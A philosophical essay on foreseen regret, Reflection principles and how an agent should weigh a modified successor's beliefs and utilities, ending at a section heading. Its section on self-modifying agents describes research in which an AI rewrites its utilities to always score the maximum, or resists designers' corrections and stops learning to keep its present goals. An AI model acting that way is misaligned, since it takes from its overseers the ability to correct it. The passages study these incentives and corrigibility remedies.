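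But the moment in this calculation isn't a fixed time, so ordinary Reflection doesn't justify the calculation. Pruss (2015) justifies it in *Van Fraassen's reflection principle*. The credences of an agent that keeps conditionalizing form a martingale, a sequence in which the expected next value is always the present one. By Doob's optional sampling theorem, an agent that is certain to remain rational should therefore have a present credence equal to its expected credence at any later *stopping time*. A stopping time is a moment, fixed or variable, whose arrival can be determined from the data gathered up to that point.

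Pruss imagines a slightly crooked scientist with a grant for a dozen experiments. She won't fake data or believe anything contrary to the evidence, but she will stop as soon as the results confirm her pet theory. Suppose her credence in the theory is 0.5, and each experiment has a 2/3 chance of a favourable result if the theory is true and 1/3 if it is false. She stops when she has two more favourable results than unfavourable ones, which brings her credence to 0.8. She has about a 56 per cent chance of reaching that point within twelve experiments. If she doesn't, her final credence will average about 0.12. Her expected final credence is therefore 0.56 × 0.8 + 0.44 × 0.12, which is again 0.5. Pruss still thinks she lacks integrity, but her choice of when to stop can't change her expected credence.

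The same reasoning explains why learning that one's credence will reach 0.4 is a reason to adopt 0.4. When the successor's credence first reaches 0.4, the successor can tell that this has happened, so its credence already takes that fact into account. The present agent has no information to add, and it would also arrive at 0.4 from whatever evidence brings the successor there.

If the successor can't recognise the moment, the present agent may know something that the successor doesn't. In the cable guy example, the successor's credence in a morning arrival at the moment halfway between 8 am and his arrival averages 1 − ln 2, or about 0.31. This average is no reason to lower today's credence, because anyone who could identify the halfway moment could work out when the cable guy will come. If the moment is 9 am, he comes at 10. The successor's credence at 9 am is 3/7, so if the agent learned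 today that its credence at the halfway moment would be 3/7, it should be certain of a morning arrival.

In *Stopping to Reflect* (2004), which Hájek cites on this point, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane reply to Arntzenius's examples against Reflection and conditionalization, and argue that neither principle is mandatory for a rational agent. They consider an agent that gathers information and conditionalizes, but for which "later" is not a stopping time. When the later moment comes, the agent's credence that it has come is strictly between 0 and 1. The previous section's example of a tape that an associate starts just before 6 pm has the same feature, since the agent watching it can't tell when it is 6 pm. A known time therefore settles the choice only if the successor will know when that time has arrived.

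We can also use stopping times to prove that knowing the amount of regret is enough to reject an option, even if the agent doesn't know when the regret will come. Suppose the agent is certain that its regret about an option will at some time be at least $1. The first time the regret is that large is a stopping time, and the average regret at that time is at least $1, so the other option is at least $1 better today. This proof requires both options to have finite expected utilities, but it doesn't limit how long the agent may have to wait.

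An *expected* amount of regret at an unspecified time isn't enough to rule out an option, however. Kierland and colleagues' most general principle forbids an option if expected future gladness about it has "some particular negative value" at some future time, even if the agent can't specify that time. At the halfway moment, the agent's expected gladness about a morning bet is about −$7.73, so the principle, read literally, would forbid the bet. They intend the principle to agree with expected utility, and it does if we restrict it to stopping times.

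An agent that expects only to learn can therefore rely on regret it is certain to feel if the regret will come at a time the agent can recognise, or if the regret is sure to reach some fixed positive amount, whenever that happens. The cable guy case meets neither condition. The agent might already have won by any given time, and the chance that its regret ever reaches m dollars is 20/(20 + m), which is less than 1 for every positive m. For a regret of one cent, the chance is about 99.95 per cent.

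### Open and closed ranges

Van Fraassen's 1995 version of Reflection requires an agent's present opinion to lie within the range of opinions it may have at a given later time. Kierland and colleagues consider an agent that is certain its credence will enter some range but doesn't know when. They find that the requirement still holds if the range is closed, meaning that it includes its endpoints, but can fail if the range leaves one out.

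The cable guy case is their counterexample. The agent is certain that its credence in a morning arrival will at some time be at least 0 and less than 0.5. Its present credence of 0.5 is outside that range but still correct. If the range is extended to include 0.5, the present credence lies inside it, at the upper edge.

If the successor's credence enters a closed range, there is a first moment at which it is inside. The successor can recognise that moment, and since all its possible credences at that moment lie in the range, so does their average. If the range is open, there may be no such moment. For example, a credence that slides down from 0.5 has no first moment below 0.5, so there is no stopping time at which to take the average.

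In their contrasting example, an agent has credence 0.5 in a claim and is certain that at some unspecified time its credence will be below 0.4. This agent is incoherent, because its present credence should be at most 0.4. It can be exactly 0.4, as when the cable guy's window runs from 8 am to 6 pm and the agent considers a bet that he will come by noon. The agent's credence is 4/10 now and is certain to fall below that as soon as any time passes.

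If the time is fixed and recognisable, a range that excludes its endpoint also constrains the agent's credence today. An agent that is certain its credence will be below 0.5 at noon tomorrow should have a credence below 0.5 today, because today's credence should be the average of those it might have then, and an average of numbers below 0.5 is also below 0.5. So Hájek was right that the time makes a difference, but only to whether today's credence can equal the endpoint.

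The same holds for choices. If an agent is certain that it will regret an option at some unknown moment, by some unknown amount, the other option must be at least as good today. If the option it will regret were better today by 1, the agent's expected gladness at the first moment when its gladness is no longer positive would have to be 1, which is impossible. The option it will regret can therefore tie exactly with the other but can't be better, and ACF is mistaken only in treating the tie as a defeat.

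### An exception for infinite lotteries

The claim that certain regret at a known time settles the choice relies on *countable additivity*, which extends the addition axiom from the first section to an infinite list of incompatible claims. Easwaran explains in *Why Countable Additivity?* that Kolmogorov endorsed the extension, while many philosophers follow de Finetti in rejecting it. One objection is that it rules out a fair lottery over all the whole numbers. Each number in such a lottery must have credence 0, because any larger credence would add up to more than 1 across enough numbers. Countable additivity then implies that the credence that some number will win is also 0, when it should be 1.

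Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld showed in *Reasoning to a Foregone Conclusion* (1996) that without countable additivity an agent can be certain before an experiment that the result will raise its credence in a hypothesis. Pruss's scientist can't be certain of this, whatever rule she uses to decide when to stop.

In one case of this kind, someone tosses a fair coin, hides the result and then picks a whole number. After heads, they pick 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8 and so on. After tails, they pick by a fair lottery over all the whole numbers from 1 up. At noon tomorrow the agent will learn the number. If it is 3, its probability was 1/8 given heads and 0 given tails, so a successor that conditionalizes will be certain of heads. Any other number would also make it certain of heads.

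The agent's credence in heads is 0.5 today, and it knows this credence will be 1 at noon tomorrow. If it bets $10 at even odds on tails rather than heads, it is certain to regret the choice by $20 at noon. It knows both the time and the amount of the regret, but by its present credences the two bets are equally good. If a winning bet on tails made a profit of $12, the agent would expect to gain $1 from it and would prefer it to the bet on heads. Reflection, Quantified Reflection and the principle of Expected Future Gladness all fail for this agent.

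Good's theorem fails too. The successor would risk $19 to win $1 on heads. The present agent expects to lose $9 from that bet, so it would pay to prevent its successor from learning the number. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld discuss agents that pay to avoid free information in this way.

Easwaran would deny that the fair lottery has genuine probabilities. He compares it with a lottery like the one used after heads. Every number has a better chance in that lottery than in the fair one, so every ticket-holder would want to swap. Easwaran thinks it absurd that a change of lottery could improve everyone's chances when each lottery has exactly one winner. He also gives a Dutch book argument against violating countable additivity, in which the agent finds each bet strictly favourable. That argument doesn't extend to larger infinities, which answers the charge that countable additivity is an arbitrary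 place to stop.

Howson (2014), in *Finite additivity, another lottery paradox and conditionalisation*, sides with de Finetti and gives up conditionalization as a general rule when credences are only finitely additive. The successor then doesn't have to become certain of heads, and the foreseen regret may never arise. Anyone who wants to keep both the fair lottery and conditionalization has to give up Reflection instead.

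Easwaran's argument from the swap is persuasive, and most agents can avoid the problem anyway. If an agent can make only finitely many different observations before the appointed time, finite additivity is enough to show that its average regret is positive. An agent that reads its evidence from an instrument with a fixed number of digits meets this condition.

### Regret that will pass

When Pruss described the cable guy case to Clare Pruss, she suggested that an agent should try to avoid only *final* regrets. People often expect a regret to be temporary. For example, a volunteer may know that during an onerous job they will wish they had never signed up, but that afterwards they will be glad they did. Pruss notes that in all the cases that had been troubling him, regret is certain at some point but not at the end. In the cable guy case, final regret isn't certain because the cable guy comes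 in the chosen half of the day half the time.

This proposal handles the cable guy case correctly and is close to the end-of-the-day rule of Kierland and colleagues. But it is narrower than it needs to be for an agent that only learns. If such an agent is certain that at 9 am it will regret its choice and will know that it is 9 am, it should choose the other option today, whether or not the regret will last.

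Suppose the volunteer is certain today that at noon on Saturday they will regret signing up, and that on Sunday they will be glad they did. If they changed only by learning, the foreseen regret would make refusing the better choice today and the foreseen gladness would make signing up better, which is a contradiction. So a regret that the agent knows to be temporary must come partly from something other than evidence. Perhaps the volunteer will be tired on Saturday, and so will care more about stopping than they do now or be unable to think clearly about how Sunday will feel. They can discount Saturday's regret if they think it comes from tiredness, but not just because Sunday's gladness comes later.

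An agent that expects several modifications has a further reason not to always defer to its last successor, which may have forgotten relevant evidence. Kierland and colleagues look to the end of the day because an agent that never forgets is best informed then. They mention that, if it weren't for forgetting, one could always use the last moment of the agent's life. Suppose the agent drills in the north and finds water, but years later loses its memory of the well and keeps only the unfavourable report. Its last successor will think it should have drilled in the south, so the agent should instead consult the earlier successor that saw the water.

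## When the successor will want different things

A successor with new utilities may regret today's choice even if it agrees with the present agent about every fact. The tests for trusting a better-informed successor don't show whether this regret should count.

### Desire Reflection

Arntzenius starts from the maxim that a rational person shouldn't be able to foresee regretting their decisions. He names it after Édith Piaf, who sang that she regretted nothing. *Desire Reflection* makes it precise:

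Des_now(X) = E_now(Des_later(X))

Des is the desirability of X, all things considered, and E is an expected value. The principle requires an agent to want X today exactly as much as it expects to want X later.

Desire Reflection allows foreseeable changes of taste. If you prefer the taste of bananas today but know that you will prefer the taste of oranges tomorrow, you should already want an orange for tomorrow's lunch. You violate Desire Reflection if you want a banana for that lunch while knowing that tomorrow morning you will want an orange for it.

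Arntzenius supports the principle with an example about a breakfast stand that brings you orange juice every morning unless you change the order. Today you would pay 10 cents to have coffee instead of juice the day after tomorrow. Tomorrow you will prefer juice for that morning and would pay 10 cents to get it. The merchant can charge you 10 cents today to switch the order to coffee and 10 cents tomorrow to switch it back. You are then 20 cents poorer and get the juice you would have had anyway.

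If you foresee the second switch, you can decline the first and keep your 20 cents. Arntzenius accepts that this may be a way out but still finds the foreseeable change of desire "deeply worrying". He compares it to preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. An agent with those preferences can also refuse the first trade and so avoid paying to go in a circle, but something still seems wrong with its preferences.

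The comparison with circular preferences is weaker than it looks, because circular preferences all belong to one agent at one time. Your coffee preferences are consistent on each day, but today's conflict with tomorrow's, as the preferences of two rational housemates who share a breakfast order might. The conflict still leaves you worse off by today's standards, since you end up without the coffee you would have paid for. Today you would pay the merchant up to 10 cents for an order you couldn't cancel.

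Like the weaker form of Reflection, Desire Reflection permits some changes that give the agent no reason to defer. Suppose you now prefer coffee to juice by 10 cents, and a random malfunction will leave you preferring either coffee by 30 cents or juice by 10, with equal chances. On average you will still prefer coffee by 10 cents, so the change satisfies Desire Reflection.

Arntzenius leaves open whether desires at different times have a common scale, so he asks only that some permissible choice of scales satisfy the equation. An agent that is certain to reverse its preference violates the equation on every choice of scales. But if there is any chance that the successor will keep the agent's current preference, and each possible successor may have its own scale, we can enlarge the scale of the successor that keeps it until the average satisfies the equation. For a choice between two options,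 the principle then excludes little more than reversals the agent is certain of.

Arntzenius's later argument needs only Weak Desire Reflection, which forbids violations caused merely by conditionalizing on evidence.

### Judging by present utilities

An agent could choose according to its current utilities. Parfit's 1984 example of a Russian nobleman makes this look attractive. The nobleman, a young socialist, will inherit large estates in several years and intends to give the land to the peasants. He knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it, even if he later asks her to.

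*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) gives a milder case. Fernando's pension scheme offers to donate 10 per cent of his pension to effective charities once he retires, and he can't reverse the decision if he accepts. He favours the donation today but knows that in retirement he will prefer to give the money to his children.

If the nobleman seems right to sign, this may be because we share his ideals. Suppose another young nobleman cares nothing for the peasants and foresees that he will become generous with age, so he signs a document that will stop his older self from giving the land away. He follows his present utilities just as faithfully, but his case is much less appealing. So the original example doesn't show that an agent should always act on its present utilities.

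The philosophical view behind this policy is often called Humeanism. *A defense of humeanism from Nagel's persimmon* (2002) defines it as the view that an agent has a reason to do something if and only if doing it fulfils, or is a means to fulfilling, one of the agent's current desires. Thomas Nagel objects with the example of someone who has a short-lived desire today to eat a persimmon tomorrow. Nagel thinks it is clearly irrational to act on that desire, but Humeanism implies that there is a reason to. The paper replies that Humeanism can explain prudence and other conduct aimed at the future, since people have present desires about the future.

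That reply covers agents that happen to care about their successors. Pettigrew's Erik can pay an extra £50 into his pension and get a trip to a white-knuckle theme park when he is ninety. He would love the trip now but probably won't then. His present utilities already favor keeping the £50 if he wants his ninety-year-old self to have a pleasant time, but they give him no reason to refuse the trip if he doesn't care. Shemmer, in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, reports Parfit's complaint that theories of this kind can't explain why future reasons have authority now. Shemmer thinks Parfit is partly right, because future reasons sometimes have such authority.

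### Giving the successor a weight

Pettigrew's own proposal is that the agent should use a weighted average of the utilities of its past, present and future selves. It should use its present credences, because those already take account of what it knows about its other selves' opinions.

Pettigrew supports this difference by comparing the selves to members of a group. If you decide for a group, nobody can complain that you used your own credences, provided that you updated them on what you know of everyone else's, because all the members want their beliefs to be true and you have done your best to achieve that. They could complain if you used only your own utilities. In a later essay, *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he describes himself as a corporate entity made up of selves with different values.

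Suppose the present agent values A at 10 and B at 4, while its successor will value A at 0 and B at 20. Let w be the successor's weight and 1 − w the present agent's:

- A is worth 10(1 − w) + 0 × w = 10 − 10w
- B is worth 4(1 − w) + 20w = 4 + 16w

B is better when 26w is greater than 6, so the agent should choose B if the successor's weight, w, exceeds 3/13, or about 0.23. An agent that gives its successor a weight of 0.2 should choose A, although it will later regret the choice by 20 on the successor's scale.

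This threshold depends on measuring both selves' utilities on the same scale. Multiplying all the successor's utilities by a positive number k leaves its preferences unchanged, including those about gambles, but moves the threshold to 3/(3 + 10k).

| Factor k | Successor's utility for B | Weight above which B is better |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 | 6 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 200 | 0.03 |

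A weight therefore means nothing until the agent fixes the scale. One convention, the zero-one rule, gives each self's worst outcome the value 0 and its best the value 1. If A and B are the only outcomes, the threshold is one half. But suppose there is also a third, unavailable outcome, which the successor values at 200 and the present agent at 4. B then falls to 0.1 on the successor's scale, and the threshold rises to 10/11. It is hard to see why an unavailable outcome should matter so much.

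Pettigrew acknowledges that the scales may not be comparable. Many people deny that we can compare the utilities of different individuals, and Briggs argued in 2015 that the same problem arises between a single person's selves. Anyone who accepts that argument can't use the weighted average.

Pettigrew also worries that his rule may give different answers when the same choice is described in more or less detail. In his example, he is deciding whether to adopt a girl called Sophie, who could turn out to be an introvert or an extrovert. His utilities for these two outcomes will change twice as he learns about her over ten years, but at every stage his expected utility will be 2 for being her parent and 1 for not adopting, so the rule recommends adoption. He then treats each combination of Sophie's temperament and the course his opinions might take as a separate case, and averages his three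 selves' utilities in each case with equal weights. The value of adopting is now 0, so the rule recommends against it.

The second calculation appears to contain a mistake, at least in the 2018 draft. It gives Sophie's two temperaments equal probability in every case, even where Pettigrew has become certain of one of them. So it includes a one-in-three chance that he will be certain and wrong, which the credences in his example rule out. If we correct the probabilities, adoption is worth 2 on both descriptions. The two descriptions always agree if the agent conditionalizes, the weights are fixed and each self knows its own utilities. They can still disagree if the weights depend on how the future turns out, which Pettigrew's rule allows. His remedy is to describe outcomes in enough detail to specify everything any of the agent's selves will ever care about.

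### Two reasons for the weight

An agent might give weight to what its successor will want because the successor will live with the consequences. That gives the successor a claim to consideration even if its new values are no better than the old ones. Pettigrew's comparison of an agent's selves to a group supports this kind of weight. *Moral Choices for Our Future Selves* (Viganò 2023) treats prudence towards one's future selves as a moral requirement.

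The agent might instead think its present utilities are mistaken and the modification could correct them. Suppose it has credence c that the successor's utilities are right and credence 1 − c that its own are. If both sets use the same scale, the calculation is the same as before and B is better when c exceeds 3/13, although c measures the agent's confidence in the modification rather than its concern for the successor.

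We can separate the two reasons by supposing somebody cancels the modification after the agent has learned what it would have come to want. No successor will now want B, so the successor's claims no longer give the agent a reason to choose it. But if the agent thought the modification would have corrected a mistake, it still has that reason to choose B.

The cause of the change also affects the two weights differently. If a drug would change the agent's utilities at random, the agent should have little confidence that the new ones are an improvement, but its successor will still have to live with the outcome. The nobleman can consistently think that his older self's values will be corrupt and still keep a house for him.

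*Strategic Attribute Learning* (2024), an economic model of how people gather information before a decision, makes a similar distinction for agents whose preferences may change between learning and deciding. According to the paper, the initial utility function is the more appropriate standard if the change comes from succumbing to temptation, but the later one seems better if the change comes from new circumstances, such as illness or parenthood. An agent that knows its preferences may change, which the model calls sophisticated, also adjusts what it learns about because it expects its successor to use the information differently.

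Desire Reflection suits the second reason much better than the first. An agent that expects a correction should already be moving its all-things-considered utilities towards the corrected ones, just as it would move its credence towards an expert's. An agent that thinks only that its successor matters has no reason to do this. It might give the successor a weight of 0.1, choose A, and be certain that the successor will wish it had chosen B. This violates Desire Reflection but doesn't show that the agent has made a mistake.

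How much weight the successor's claims deserve might depend on what makes it the same agent. In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) argues that different views of personal identity support different moral claims. If being the same person is a matter of degree, the strength of a later self's claims might be too. A drastic modification would then weaken the successor's claims while creating the sharpest conflict between what it wants and what the current agent wants. This discount wouldn't apply to the successor's corrections, because good advice may come from someone very unlike oneself.

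### When the choice decides who the successor will be

So far we have assumed that the successor will want the same things whichever option the agent chooses, but many important choices affect what it will want. *Prudence for changing selves* (Bykvist, 2006) describes a choice about marriage in which you would come to prefer single life if you married, and married life if you stayed single. You would regret either option, so foreseen regret can't settle the choice.

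Bykvist thinks you should judge each life by how you would feel about it while leading it, and ignore how you would feel about a life you never led. Suppose your married self would value marriage at 6 and single life at 8, while your single self would value single life at 3 and marriage at 5. Each self would regret the choice, because it would rate the other life 2 points higher. Bykvist would compare only the 6 and the 3, and so favour marriage.

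That comparison requires even more of the scale than Pettigrew's average did in the earlier example. If we add 4 to both of the single self's utilities, its preferences and regret stay the same, but single life now scores highest, at 7. When the successor's utilities were the same whichever option the agent chose, adding a constant raised A and B equally and didn't change their ranking. Bykvist raises a further difficulty in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, arguing that we risk incoherence if our preferences determine what is better for us and our desires also determine what is good for us.

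In Pettigrew's example, Aneri has to choose between joining the police and working as a conservation officer. The conservation job suits her present values. If she joins the police, she will probably come to value conformity more, and her new values will suit police work slightly better than her present values suit conservation. On Bykvist's view, this advantage is a reason to join the police. If only her present values count, she should take the conservation job.

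An agent may instead expect to be glad whichever option it chooses. *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (Harman 2009) begins with a case in which foreseen gladness is a good guide. Harman is deciding whether to work on a paper or see a film, realizes that tomorrow she will be glad if she worked, and concludes that she should work. But a fourteen-year-old could argue likewise that she should have a child now, because she will love the child and be glad that it exists. Parents of a deaf baby could argue that they shouldn't give the child a cochlear implant, because they will love the person that a deaf childhood helps to form. Harman thinks these last two arguments go wrong somewhere.

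The gladness in these cases is reasonable, as it is when parents love the child they have and don't wish for a different one. Harman sets aside drugs that would warp the agent's judgement and discoveries that would rest on misleading evidence. She then considers *Reflection for Desires*, a principle that might justify the reasoning. On this principle, if you reasonably believe that you will later reasonably prefer something, and that you won't then be in a worse position to judge the facts or their value, you should prefer it now.

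Harman points out that this principle applies only once the agent has settled on a choice. Until then, the fourteen-year-old can predict only that she will be glad she had a child now if she has one, and glad she waited if she waits. If she reasoned from both predictions in the same way, she would conclude both that she should have a child now and that she shouldn't. Harman notes that this contradiction shows that the reasoning sometimes fails, but not why.

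A successor can be glad of a choice partly because the choice created the attachment that makes her glad. In Pettigrew's example, Deborah has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty, but if she waits three months, there will be no such risk. Whichever she does, she would love the resulting child just as much and prefer having that child to having any other. Since she will be glad either way, her gladness is no evidence about which choice is better.

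In Harman's paper-or-film case, by contrast, if she had gone to the film, she would probably have regretted it the next morning, so expecting to be glad she worked does count in favour of working. An agent should therefore predict, for each option, whether the successor it would have after choosing that option would be glad of the choice. If both successors would be glad, or both sorry, the agent has to compare the options in some other way.

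### Changes that the agent can't assess beforehand

These comparisons assume that the agent can tell what its successor will want. L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that this is sometimes impossible. People can learn what some experiences are like, perhaps including parenthood, only by having them. An experience can also change a person's values, and Paul calls such experiences personally transformative. Someone who can't know what an outcome will be like can't assign it a utility in the usual way, so they can't calculate the expected utility of an option that might lead to it.

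Harman replies in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* (2015) that it is possible to imagine pregnancy and parenthood beforehand. Even if it weren't, she argues, a woman could decide rationally by relying on what others say about the value of these experiences. She considers the objection that parents' testimony is unreliable because it may reflect their gladness that their children exist. As Deborah's case shows, such gladness doesn't establish what others should choose.

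Another reply is that, in Pettigrew's framework, the agent can choose without knowing what its successor will want, because the framework treats the successor's utilities as one more thing the agent may be uncertain about. In the numerical example, suppose the agent knows that its successor will value A at 0 and thinks it equally likely that the successor will value B at 20 or at 0. The successor's average utility for B is then 10, so B becomes better when the successor's weight exceeds 3/8 instead of 3/13.

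This answer works only if the agent can list the utilities its successor might have and assign credences to them. Other people's experiences can supply such a list for parenthood, but nobody can supply one for a modification that no agent has undergone. Paul also objects that a choice based on testimony alone wouldn't be authentically the agent's own. That may be a good reason for the agent to consider its own point of view as well, but it isn't a reason to ignore the testimony.

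A successor's approval is poor evidence that a modification was good if the modification itself caused the approval. Pettigrew discusses a test that judges whether a *nudge*, an intervention that steers people's choices, was legitimate by asking the people who were nudged. Paul and Cass Sunstein pointed out in 2019 that if the nudge leads to a personally transformative experience, people may approve of the nudge afterwards only because it changed their values. An agent that plans to ask its successor whether a modification was a good idea faces the same problem.

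### Agents that can rewrite their utilities

Everitt and colleagues study an agent that selects, at each step, an ordinary action and the utility function its successor will have at the next step. Each step yields a utility between 0 and 1. The agent discounts the future by a factor γ, so the next step counts γ times as much as the present one, the step after that γ² times, and so on. Its discounted total is at most 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9.

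They compare the hedonistic and realistic agents from the first section with a third, ignorant kind. Each has its own *value function*, or way of scoring possible futures. We can apply all three to the earlier numbers by supposing that the agent may replace its own utilities (A 10, B 4) with the successor's (A 0, B 20) before the choice between A and B comes up. (Dividing every utility by 20 would fit them into the model's range.)

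| Value function | Utilities used to score the future | Choice it expects after the change | Score for keeping its utilities | Score for changing them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | those it will have then | B | 10 | 20 |
| Ignorant | present ones | A | 10 | 10 |
| Realistic | present ones | B | 10 | 4 |

The hedonistic agent makes the change because it will be more satisfied afterwards. Everitt and colleagues prove that an optimal choice for this agent is to adopt a utility function that always returns the maximum, which guarantees a score of 1/(1 − γ) whatever happens. After that, it may care only about surviving to enjoy its score, or it may not even mind being shut down.

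The ignorant agent also judges by its present utilities, but it predicts its future behaviour as if it couldn't modify itself. It expects to choose A whether or not it makes the change, so it is indifferent to the change and may damage itself by accident.

The realistic agent refuses, because it foresees that its successor would choose B, which the agent values at only 4. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also choose optimally by its original utilities. The proof works one step at a time. Every observation has a positive probability in the model, so adopting a policy that would choose badly after any one of them would give the agent less expected utility than keeping its current policy. An optimal agent therefore wouldn't adopt it.

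Under the theorem, the agent may still modify itself, for example by rewriting its code to run faster, as long as it goes on choosing equally well. The theorem doesn't guarantee good behaviour in situations that the agent's own choices will never lead to. *Model-based Utility Functions* showed that one optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified. Everitt and colleagues' theorem is stronger because it shows that every optimal policy makes only harmless changes, however the agent breaks ties.

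The theorem assumes that the agent maximizes perfectly, knows what each modification would do, and can make any modification at any time. It doesn't cover changes that other people make to the agent. It also assumes that neither the agent's utilities nor its beliefs about the environment depend on which modifications it has made. The assumption about utilities excludes an agent that follows Pettigrew, because its utility for an outcome depends partly on what its successor will want. The theorem therefore shows what an agent will do if it judges only by its present utilities, but not whether it ought to give its successor's new utilities some weight.

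Giving weight to a successor's values carries a danger. Suppose an agent values A at 10 and can choose it while also making its successor value every outcome at 20. If the successor's values get weight w, A is worth 10(1 − w) + 20w = 10 + 10w instead of 10. Any positive weight therefore gives the agent a reason to create a successor that is easy to please. Bykvist's view seems to face the same difficulty, because a person who would be content with anything would feel very good about any life. A successor's claims may matter once the agent is going to have that successor, but this needn't be a reason to create a more contented one.

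*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives a formal test for this incentive. The test takes every future in which the agent's goal has changed and caps its value at what it would have been if the goal had stayed the same. If the cap changes which actions are best, the agent had an incentive to tamper with its goal. In the example, the cap reduces 10 + 10w to 10, so the agent no longer gains anything by making its successor easier to please.

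The realistic agent has the opposite problem. Everitt and colleagues point out that it will resist its designers if they try to correct utilities they specified wrongly. If it is supposed to learn its utilities over time, it will want to turn itself into an agent that doesn't learn. It may also stop exploring its environment, since exploring usually lowers its expected utility by its current estimates. *Corrigibility Transformation* aims to construct goals that accept updates, so that the agent has no incentive to preserve its present goal. It extends this to other agents with the condition that a goal be *recursively corrigible*, meaning that any agents the goal creates an incentive to build also have recursively corrigible goals.

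### Agents that make small mistakes

A real agent won't always find the best action, and its mistakes can affect which successor it chooses. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, extend the model to an agent that may fall short of the best possible expected utility by a small amount ε. They find that after t steps of possible self-modification, its expected loss from that point on can be as large as

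ε / γ^(t − 1)

up to the maximum of 1/(1 − γ). If γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.01, the possible loss grows about tenfold every 22 steps. By step 67, it can reach 10, which is everything the agent could have gained from then on.

This happens because the agent discounts the future. Losing 10 at step 67 counts for only 10 × 0.9^66 today, or slightly less than 0.01. The agent can therefore adopt a policy that will ruin everything from step 67 onwards and still be within its permitted error. This is harmless if only the discounted total matters. But designers often use discounting only because it makes long-term planning manageable, and they may care a great deal about step 67.

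Tětek and colleagues also consider agents that maximize perfectly but have slightly wrong utilities, beliefs or discount factors, and these errors don't build up in the same way. If each step's utility is wrong by at most 0.01 and γ is 0.9, the loss is at most 2 × 0.01 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.2, however long the agent has been able to modify itself. The agent never makes a change that is worse by its slightly mistaken standards, so its successors make the same mistakes but no larger ones.

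These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that a typical agent would deteriorate so badly. Like Everitt and colleagues, they assume that the agent can modify itself however it likes, and they also assume that no human operator can correct it. Telling the agent how large its errors may be wouldn't necessarily help, since it could make equally large errors when reasoning about its own errors.

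A modification can also improve the successor's performance while damaging its ability to learn. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) discusses this conflict, which Wang and colleagues identified in 2025. If an agent can expand the range of hypotheses it can represent without limit, a finite number of corrections may no longer teach it how to behave in new cases. An agent that accepts new values because they may correct a mistake should therefore check whether its successor could still discover that those values were wrong.

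## Foreseen regret in Newcomb's problem and similar choices

The earlier calculations about agents that only learn assumed that the facts determining the payoff have the same probability whichever option the agent chooses. In Newcomb's problem, the choice is evidence about those facts, and philosophers disagree about whether the agent should act on the regret it foresees.

### Mary's two boxes

Robert Nozick made the problem famous in a 1969 article. In the version Arntzenius uses, Mary may take box A alone or both A and B, and she keeps what is inside. Box B holds $1. A predictor has put $10 in box A if he predicted that she would take it alone, and nothing if he predicted that she would take both. Mary thinks he is 90 per cent reliable whichever choice she makes, and each dollar is worth one unit of utility to her.

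*Evidential decision theory* weights each outcome by the agent's credence in it given the act:

EU(act) = Σ P(outcome | act) × U(outcome)

- A alone: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9
- Both: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2

By this rule, Mary should take A alone.

*Causal decision theory*, in David Lewis's formulation, starts from a list of causal situations K, meaning the possible ways in which outcomes might depend on what the agent does. It weights each situation by the agent's credence in it, without conditioning on the act:

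CU(act) = Σ P(K) × EU_K(act)

EU_K(act) is the act's expected utility if K is the actual situation. Here the situations are "box A is full" and "box A is empty", and nothing Mary does now can change which is actual. If her credence that box A is full is q, taking A alone is worth 10q and taking both is worth 10q + 1, so she should take both whatever q is.

Weirich (2015), reviewing Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, describes the dispute between evidential and causal decision theory as one over whether to choose the option that is the best news or the one that has the best effects. In most choices these are the same option, so the two theories agree.

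People who take A alone leave with $9 on average, and people who take both leave with $2. Defenders of evidential decision theory ask why causal theorists aren't rich if they are so rational. Arntzenius answers with a variant in which Mary sees inside both boxes before she chooses, and the predictor still rewards those who will take A alone. Followers of either theory would take both, and would find box A empty. Someone insane enough to leave a visible dollar on the table would get $10, but he doesn't think this makes them more rational. (An agent that can modify itself before the prediction has a different choice, because it can still affect what goes into the box.)

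### Advice from a better-informed friend

Arntzenius then delays the payment. Mary types her choice into a computer, and an hour later the game-master reads it and hands over the money. During that hour she sees what is in the boxes, but by then she isn't quite sure what she typed. If box A is empty, taking A alone is worth 0 to her and taking both is worth 1. If it is full, the values are 10 and 11. Either way she will hope that she typed "both", and she knows this while she is typing. If she follows evidential decision theory, she takes A alone and is certain to regret it by 1.

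Because Mary is unsure of her memory, both acts are still possible as far as she knows, so she can still compare them. Arntzenius also suggests a version without forgetting, in which Mary shares a bank account with Rosie, who makes the choice, and Mary is unsure throughout what Rosie has chosen.

He counts this against evidential decision theory because it violates *Weak Desire Reflection*, which applies Desire Reflection only to changes that come from conditionalizing on evidence.

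His argument for it begins with a friend who had the same credences and utilities as you but has since learned more. She isn't allowed to tell you what she learned, only what to do. Surely you should follow her advice, and a future self who differs from you only in being better informed deserves the same trust. Schwarz finds the argument persuasive in *Preference Reflection (EDC, ch.7, part 2)*, one of a series of blog posts on Ahmed's book. In Newcomb's problem you don't need the friend, because you already know what she would advise.

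A follower of evidential decision theory might reply that acting on this advice is bad news, because nine out of ten people who take both find box A empty. But by the same reasoning, Mary should pay up to 7 to avoid looking into the boxes before she chooses. If she looked, she would take both whatever she saw, and her present evidential calculation values taking both at 2 and taking A alone at 9.

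Lewis complained in 1981 that evidential decision theory recommends an ostrich-like policy of managing the news. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree, but think Newcomb's problem doesn't prove it. Other theories also recommend taking A alone there, and whatever their faults, they don't recommend managing the news. Isaacs and Levinstein offer a new case to support Lewis's charge.

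### Why the later values don't average out

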